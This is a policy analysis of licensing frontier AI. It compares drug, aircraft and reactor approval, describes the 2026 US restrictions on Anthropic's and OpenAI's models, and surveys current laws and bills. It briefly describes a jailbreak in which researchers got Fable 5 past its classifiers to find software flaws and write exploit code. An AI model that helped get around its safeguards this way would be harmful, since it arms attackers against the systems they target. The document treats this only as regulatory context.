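
### Accelerated approval: permission first, proof later

The closest existing model for a conditional AI licence is the FDA's accelerated approval, created in 1992 for drugs that treat serious conditions. A company can start selling a drug based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, an early sign (often tumour shrinkage, in cancer) that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or better. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if they do, and can withdraw it if they don't.

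The FDA gave the drug Zepzelca accelerated approval in June 2020 for patients whose small cell lung cancer had grown during or after chemotherapy. It withdrew that approval on 30 September 2026 because the confirmatory trial had failed to show longer survival, according to Attobrah (2026), in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*. The system worked as designed, but the process took more than six years. A separate approval, for using Zepzelca with another drug as maintenance treatment, remains in force.

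The FDA also turns weak applications away. That same month, Merck and Daiichi Sankyo withdrew an application for another lung cancer drug after the agency decided that their mid-stage trial did not justify early approval, as Choudhury reports in *Merck, Daiichi pull US application for second partnered cancer therapy*.

Once a drug is on sale, though, companies are often slow to finish the required research. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) examined 177 trials that the FDA had required for approvals between January 2012 and July 2021. The agency allowed a median of 3.5 years to complete them. By September 2021, 100 of the trials were complete or due, and 54 of those were late. Companies had fulfilled 27 of the late requirements, typically a year after the deadline, and had withdrawn the approved use in three cases.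 The other 24 trials were still unfinished, a median of 1.8 years overdue.

Deshmukh and colleagues give a better idea of how often companies meet a deadline than the official figures, which look better but leave out trials that finished late and include many that were not yet due. According to HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department, 104 of the 278 applications approved by the end of 2021 had unfinished trials, and 35 of those 104, about a third, had missed an original completion date. The four worst cases in the report were between five and almost twelve years late.

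### Did the drugs work?

*Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), from the American Association for Cancer Research, describes research by Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff on 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017, each for one use of a cancer drug. All had had at least five years for confirmation. The FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, companies or the agency had withdrawn 22%, and 15% still had trials under way. Only 43% had shown a clinical benefit. The FDA converted more than that because it often accepted further surrogate evidence, and in one case it converted an approval despite a negative confirmatory trial.

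Early permission still extended some patients' lives. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated what older Americans on Medicare, the federal insurance programme, gained from 90 cancer drug approvals granted between 2012 and 2020. It combined survival data from trials with insurance records and modelled what would have happened if patients had waited for the confirmatory results. About 179,000 people got early access and together gained about 76,000 years of life, an average of roughly five months each. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of the gain, while 41 produced none. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, above the usual American benchmarks of $100,000 to $150,000.

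A stricter regulator would have saved much of that money but lost many of those years. Naci and colleagues also found that the average time to conversion or withdrawal was 36 months for breast cancer drugs with no survival benefit, against 16 months for those with one. A company that expects bad results has less reason to hurry, because it can keep selling the drug in the meantime.

Congress tried to fix this in December 2022. The FDA must now set conditions for the confirmatory trial by the date of approval, such as enrolment targets and a completion date, and companies must report progress about every 180 days. The agency can also require the trial to be under way before it approves the drug. FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024) sets out a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. The agency can use it if a trial fails, the company does not pursue the trial diligently,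 other evidence counts against the drug, or the company's advertising is misleading. The company still gets notice, a written appeal and a meeting with the commissioner or a deputy.

In its draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), the FDA said it would generally require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. To count as under way, the trial must have a realistic completion date, credible plans and its first patients enrolled. This is because patients are less willing to join a trial and risk getting a placebo once they can get the drug from their doctor. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that confirmatory trials that began before accelerated approval tended to finish sooner, though better-organised companies may both start and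 finish earlier.

Many current approvals predate the reform, so it is too soon to judge it. Of 67 American cancer drugs awaiting confirmation in 2025, 18 had passed their deadlines, according to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*. Delays also affect studies that the FDA orders after regular approvals. In 2021 the FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, and required a further safety study of 300 patients. By late 2025 the study had enrolled 21, and the FDA has since linked dozens of cases of liver damage to the drug, according to KFF Health News' *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*. The health department says that studies can run late for legitimate reasons and that a delay does not show that a product is unsafe.

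### What the drug record means for AI

The indirect tests AI regulators have to rely on, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon, are a kind of surrogate endpoint. Cancer researchers can compare tumour shrinkage with later survival, and they have found only a weak to moderate link. AI testers have much less data on later outcomes to compare their results with. A model with a 2% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe would have a 98% chance of getting through its first year without doing so. A clean record after release is therefore poor evidence about rare failures, even though it is good evidence about common ones.

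Repeated updates weaken the comparison further. A confirmatory period of 3.5 years would outlast most frontier models, so a licensing authority would need follow-up evidence within weeks or months, and would need it again after each major update. However, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can collect data from millions of sessions much faster than a hospital can recruit patients.

The biggest difference between drugs and AI models is that models can be copied. Manufacturers and pharmacies can stop supplying a drug, but if a developer has published a model's weights, withdrawing the licence does not affect the copies people have already downloaded. Granting a licence early and requiring proof later makes sense only while the developer can still switch the model off.

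The drug record also strengthens the case for licences that expire unless the authority renews them. Accelerated approval continues until someone ends it, so the company profits from delay. If approval expired by default, delay would instead hurt the company, which is best able to prevent it.

### Aircraft and the problem of delegated inspection

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes the two main approvals an aircraft manufacturer needs from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A type certificate covers the design of the aircraft and its parts. A production certificate allows the manufacturer to build copies of that design. Defects can arise in either design or production. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight because workers had left out four bolts that the approved design required.

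Commercial flying has become very safe under this system. The large US airlines and their regional partners went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person. Certification is only part of the reason, since pilot training, air traffic control and independent crash investigation also contributed.

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every detail of every design, so it authorises manufacturers to select some of their own employees to approve work on its behalf. These employees have a duty to the FAA but are paid by the company.

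The Boeing 737 MAX showed how approval regulation can go wrong. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a sensor gave false readings, and software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had the MAX certified as an amended version of the 737, a 1960s design, and made MCAS more powerful during development.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge the work it had delegated. Boeing had not updated some certification documents as the system changed, and the panel saw signs that the company had put undue pressure on employees acting for the FAA.

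The House transportation committee's final report on the MAX (2020) was harsher. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and described the result as catastrophic. Some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also criticised FAA managers for overruling their own specialists in Boeing's favour.

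Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that kept delegation but added safeguards. The FAA must approve the individual manufacturer employees who act for it, nobody may interfere with their work, and manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems. Keeping delegation was probably the realistic choice, since the government could not easily have hired enough engineers to replace these employees.

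An AI licensing authority would face much the same temptation to delegate inspection to developers, because a few companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models. The MAX case suggests that the authority should keep enough experts of its own to know which questions to ask, and should protect company employees who report to it. Repeated updates increase the danger. Boeing's engineers changed a system after others had assessed it, and an AI developer can do the same in an afternoon. A licence should therefore require a new assessment whenever a change affects an assumption in the safety case.

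It helps that every copy of a model's weights is identical, so no single copy can have a manufacturing defect like the missing bolts. A test of one copy applies to all of them until somebody modifies one, but an undetected flaw is also in every copy from the first day.

### Reactors, staged licences and the cost of waiting

Under the traditional American system, a company needs a construction permit from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build a reactor and an operating licence to run it. The second stage lets the NRC inspect the finished plant, but it means the builder may pay for a plant it is not allowed to run. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion, against an early estimate of under $100 million. State and county officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and the plant closed in 1989 without ever operating commercially. That year the NRC introduced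 a combined licence, which settles most questions before construction begins.

No member of the public is known to have died of radiation from an accident at an American commercial reactor. The cost of achieving this is hard to establish. Reactors became much more expensive in the 1970s and 1980s, and critics of the NRC blame changing safety rules, especially those that followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Builders had to redo finished work while paying interest on their loans.

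But regulation only partly explains the rise in reactor construction costs. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) uses five decades of American data and attributes more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors outside the reactor hardware, such as the supervision of labour. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only some of that. The effects of regulation and soft factors are hard to separate completely, because a stricter rule can require more supervisors.

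Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, found that construction costs rose much less in many other countries than in the United States, and fell in some, including South Korea. All these countries license reactors, so licensing alone can't explain the American increase, although differences in how countries license them might. The figures exclude interest during construction, so they are a poor guide to the cost of delay.

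The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia illustrate the dispute. The NRC issued their combined licences in 2012. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and the project cost more than $30 billion, roughly double the original estimate. Most of the overrun arose after licensing and came from incomplete designs, faulty components and the bankruptcy of the main contractor, Westinghouse. But the builders also needed the NRC's permission for many changes during construction.

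Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in having few developers and large, expensive facilities that inspectors can find. Separate licences for training and release would also recreate Shoreham's problem, since a developer could spend billions on a model and then be unable to sell it. An authority could reduce that risk by publishing the release tests before training starts and adding new ones only when it learns of a serious danger. Late changes should at least be cheaper than they are for reactors, because adding a monitor to a model is easier than rebuilding a concrete wall.

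Waiting for approval would be far more expensive for a frontier model than for a reactor, because a model that is two years late has lost most of its commercial value, while a reactor that opens two years late can still run for decades. Mark and Scher consider approval regulation sound policy but warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. A model can also be copied out of its data centre as a file, whereas a reactor stays where the NRC licensed it.

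## What happened when the US government controlled model releases in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, the US government controlled when and to whom Anthropic and OpenAI could release their newest models, although Congress had passed no AI licensing law. It restricted Anthropic's models by legal order and OpenAI's by request. It then wrote a voluntary procedure for later models and kept the text private. Critics called the result "de facto licensing".

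The episode began in April, when Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the left-leaning Center for American Progress. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier AI on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". The delay reportedly followed calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June.

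*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) directed agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to the model, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early. The government would have up to 30 days with the model before those partners received it, so the public could wait longer than 30 days.

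The section that sets up this framework says that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence for AI models, but it does not promise that the government will never require one. A later section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days after the signing.

### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

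At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, forbidding it to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model without a licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

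Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had found it. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

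The government withdrew the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to another law firm's summary, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered them extraordinarily strong.

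Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also announced that it would give the government earlier access to some future models and their safeguards, assign staff to help with testing, and provide computing power for joint research.

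### The request to OpenAI

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. According to Axios, the government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and the next day it released GPT-5.6 to a small group.

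Accounts differ on how much say officials had over who was in that group. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that, according to the company, customers first needed government clearance. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the administration would approve customers case by case. Requiring government approval for each customer is very close to requiring a licence, whereas requiring a company to disclose who its customers are is a reporting duty.

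OpenAI said at the time that this sort of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers and people defending computer systems. The company released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after what it described as a green light from the government. Altman called his talks with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, a "collaborative back and forth", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

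### The unpublished framework

The administration completed the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The test of hacking ability and the threshold for coverage are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the White House decided not to publish it. An official quoted by The Next Web said that the government had no obligation to "broadcast" everything unclassified.

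Companies that attended a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that much of the industry did not know which models the arrangement covered or who the trusted partners were.

According to details leaked to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is an odd gap in a pre-release check, since a later suspension can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

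### How much of this was licensing?

The phrase "de facto licensing" covers three quite different arrangements. The table compares them using the usual elements of a licensing system.

| | Anthropic's models | GPT-5.6 | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export control law, on a disputed reading | A request | Executive order, voluntary |
| Published criteria | None | None | None, and the threshold is classified |
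| Conditions | Named partners at first, then three commitments | Limited preview before public release | Up to 30 days of government access, under the order |
| Reasons | None in the first letter | General security concerns | Test results shared with developers "as appropriate" |
| Appeal | None in the letters, though a customer sued | No formal decision to appeal | The order creates no enforceable rights |
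| Revocation | Commerce can reimpose the requirement | No formal permission to revoke | Not public |

The term "de facto" only partly fits Anthropic's case. Lutnick imposed a formal licence requirement, backed by penalties, on access by foreigners. The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, so only its effect on them was de facto.

Lutnick's power to do this is disputed. He used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. But the rule he cited concerns exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, whereas his letter restricted foreigners of every nationality.

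He also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Under the export rules, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it hard to fit Fable into this definition, because users see only the model's answers, never its weights or code. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce itself had said that remote use of software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked it.

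The government could answer that access may give away some of the technology after all, because a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train another model on the replies, which is called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that engineers can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules do not count sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, made the wider argument in court when it sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

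Commerce had a more orderly option under the same export rules. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control covering any model that has them. Other developers would then know whether the control applied to their models.

The lack of criteria bothered members of both parties. Two Democrats and two Republicans wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what evidence he had, who could restore access, and whether his department had held other companies' models to the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had given public notice and consulted other agencies, as it must by law before controlling an emerging technology.

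In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau at the Commerce Department, gave a House committee a partial explanation for the letter. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and had not gone through an interagency review, which he said it did not need, according to S&P Global (2026). Another developer could not use this explanation to work out whether its own model might be next.

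One possible remedy is a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. A regulator could use a similar scale to decide when to act, but it should set the thresholds itself, because developers have an interest in keeping them high.

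Whether OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 was licensed in practice depends on whether the company could have refused to limit it. No published order compelled OpenAI to do so, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline. Kessler later said that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if companies do not follow the path in the executive order. He came close to saying that the voluntary scheme carries a penalty. The label "de facto licensing" therefore fits GPT-5.6 well.

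The August framework is harder to judge. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, argues that the framework would push developers to take part even without threats. Because the test is classified, a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered, and participants also help choose who gets early access. A developer could still decline and bet that the government will not escalate, but Reddy thinks the events of June made this unlikely. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written before the framework was finished, identified a risk of gaps in coverage if major developers stayed out.

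### Was the danger real, and was the motive political?

The Center for American Progress argues that secret criteria invite abuse. Officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. They could hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival, perhaps a company the president's family had invested in. They could also demand changes to a model's political content before allowing its release. The Center does not claim that any of these things happened.

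The Center has some grounds for suspicion. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to label the company a "supply chain risk". According to Reddy, the dispute began after Anthropic objected to the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Center also cites an earlier executive order against "woke AI" as evidence that the administration wants to influence what models say.

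The administration says it acted on security grounds. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about the models with the White House. Kessler would not confirm this, but told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". According to TechSpot, the limited release of GPT-5.6 was meant to let intelligence agencies find threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. Lutnick's public explanation for lifting the controls on Fable was vaguer: the government had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

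The general worry about these models was reasonable. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually get past them. Mayer Brown has doubts about the law but thinks the fear of foreign military use had a factual basis. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

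The evidence that Amazon's jailbreak justified a recall is much weaker. If older models could do the same things, removing Fable left attackers with nearly the same tools. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases, because no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

The evidence about the government's motive is mixed. The government also restricted OpenAI, which had signed a contract with the Defense Department, and it let Fable return after 18 days. Neither fact fits well with a simple vendetta against Anthropic. But people outside the government can't properly compare the two decisions without seeing the standard behind them. This is the strongest part of the Center's argument because it applies even if every official acted in good faith.

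These critics all support some government power over model releases. Anthropic said on the day of the order that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* for a clearly defined procedure to restrict or pause dangerous models. The Center for American Progress would give the president temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

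### Lessons for a licensing law

The episode shows that a government can act on frontier models quickly. Anthropic's models were back in 18 days, and GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to public release in 13. Drug and reactor approvals take far longer. Within those weeks, CAISI tested a new safeguard. Officials also let trusted partners use Mythos 5 while Fable 5 stayed offline, which is the kind of tailored permission conditional licensing is meant to provide.

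But supporters of licensing should be careful with these numbers. The government moved quickly partly because it skipped steps that a good statute would probably require, such as giving written reasons and letting the developer respond. Both companies also cooperated, and the government was mainly worried about hacking. A review would take longer if it also covered biological weapons or if the developer fought every decision.

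The episode doesn't give opponents of licensing much support either. The decisions looked arbitrary largely because nobody had published any rules, so they are poor evidence about a system that has rules. They do show how much a sudden suspension can harm customers. Those who had built products on Fable 5 lost it without warning, and Spencer Fane notes that neither the controls nor the settlement protected them. The firm now advises companies to write contracts that cover the government shutting down a model and to have a second model ready.

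It is also unclear whether the controls made anyone safer. To find out, researchers would need to know what attackers would have done with Fable 5 during those 18 days and what security teams would have fixed with it.

A licensing statute would not automatically end this kind of improvisation. Lutnick was already relying on a broad reading of a statute, and the disclaimer in the president's order did not stop him. If Congress created an AI licence with published criteria and a right of appeal but left the export powers unchanged, officials could bypass the new system with another private letter. The Center for American Progress would therefore apply its safeguards to any government restriction on an AI model, whichever law officials relied on.

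## How close do current laws and bills come to licensing?

In December 2026, no American AI law required licensing, in which a developer needs the government's permission before training or releasing a frontier model. But some laws come closer to licensing than others. The mildest require a developer to publish a safety plan. Stricter laws also require the developer to hire an outsider to check that it follows the plan, and even stricter ones require the plan to meet a standard set by the government. Some laws let the government order a developer to stop training or releasing a model.

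The table compares the main laws and proposals. Most of them combine several of these duties.

| | Threshold | Main duty | Who judges safety | Power to stop a model | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety plan | Developer | None | In force |
| RAISE Act, New York | Much the same | Much the same, plus registration | Developer | None | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
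| SB 315, Illinois | Large frontier developers | Safety plan and outside audit | Developer, with an auditor checking compliance | None | Passed in 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Developer, then the European Commission | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall | Commission's powers in force since August 2026 |
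| China's generative AI rules | Public services that could influence opinion | Security assessment and filing | Cyberspace Administration of China | Regulator can refuse the filing | In force since 2023 |
| FRONTIER Act, US House | 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for bigger companies | Safety plan, audit and independent verification | Licensed verifiers | Commerce secretary's order | In committee, under revision |
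| Senate draft | Most advanced models | Duty of care | In dispute | Government can block a release | Under negotiation |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, US Senate | 10²⁶ operations | Take part in federal tests before deployment | Department of Energy runs the tests | Developers that don't take part can't deploy | Introduced in 2025, not enacted |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Very large models, plus a revenue or spending test | Testing, reports and outside evaluation | Developer and registered evaluators | Federal judge's order | Private draft |

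### The states: publish a plan and follow it

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Because each company chooses its own risk thresholds, a developer faces more legal risk for breaking a strict plan than for following a weak one.

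New York's legislature passed a tougher rule in June 2025. Its version of the RAISE Act would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. No official would have checked for that risk before release, but the prohibition would have set a public standard. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's. The amended law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires large developers to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

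Illinois's SB 315 adds an outside audit of whether a company has followed its own plan. Such an audit can't establish that the plan was good enough.

In September 2026, President Trump and six technology chief executives signed a voluntary accord that addresses some of the same issues. It relies largely on measures such as internal and external audits but allows for later regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

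### Europe can recall a model, and China can hold one back

The EU delayed its rules for high-risk systems in 2026, but its rules for general-purpose models went ahead. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, a risk that could spread widely across the EU. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

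These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself and require new safeguards. If these measures are not enough, it can restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives the Commission much more power over frontier models than any American state has. But a provider can launch a model without the Commission's approval, even while officials are still reading the documents.

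China comes closest to licensing. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Although this is formally only a filing, in practice companies wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

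A Chinese technical standard from 2024 sets precise thresholds for such a test. The company must have at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. It must also have at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. But the standard mostly covers what the model tells its users, including political content. Research and internal use are exempt as long as the company does not offer the service to the public in China. A Chinese developer can therefore run a dangerous model inside its own laboratory without permission, even though it may need permission to launch a harmless chatbot.

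### The FRONTIER Act licenses the inspectors

The most detailed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader discussion draft from June that included a three-year restriction on state laws.

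As introduced, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. It has three tiers of duties:

- Every developer of such a model must publish a report when it releases one, and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year.
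- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire an independent verifier, which judges whether their precautions are adequate.

A company has to meet both the revenue and the spending test to enter a higher tier, so a laboratory with billions in investment but nothing to sell would stay in the lowest one. If it never released a model, it would have to do little except report incidents. The new under secretary for AI security, who would be in charge, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That limit is strange because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power.

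One provision resembles a licence but requires only registration. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement each year and paying a fee, and the penalty for violations is $10,000 a day. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives the under secretary no power to reject it because a model is dangerous.

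The bill does contain a real licence, for organisations that verify developers' precautions. To get one, an organisation must show the under secretary that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. It must then report on each client at least every six months. The under secretary must revoke its licence if its methods become obsolete, or if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but they would still depend on developers for their income, as the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA depended on Boeing.

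### When do the benefits outweigh a catastrophe?

Verifiers would need a standard, and the bill treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if they ensure that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control.

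This is a cost-benefit test, and it could permit a great deal of risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model will bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 2% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the model passes. A $1 billion safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would reduce the expected loss by $10 billion, but the definition doesn't require it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. A better test would compare the cost of each further precaution with the expected losses it would prevent.

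The test also depends on numbers that nobody has. Developers know the most about their models' likely benefits but have a strong incentive to be optimistic about them, and the chance of a catastrophe is even harder to estimate. A verifier would have to present a policy judgement as a professional finding, as in Wagner's "science charade".

A bigger gap is that the bill lists no penalty for running a model with inadequate precautions. If the verifier finds a developer's precautions inadequate, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier then has a week to give its opinion on that response. A developer can face penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, denying it access or missing a filing. Later regulations might require corrective action, but the bill is vague about this.

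Trahan's November revision of the bill would add corrective orders, which would matter most when a model is unsafe by the bill's own standard but catastrophe is not yet imminent. The revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

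The two versions also treat state law differently. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for third-party auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of what this clause targets. Under the revision, federal law would set a minimum, and state laws that protect the public more would remain in force, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains. Someone would have to decide which laws those are, and a state law that required faster incident reports but weaker audits, for example, would be hard to classify.

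### How the bill would stop a model

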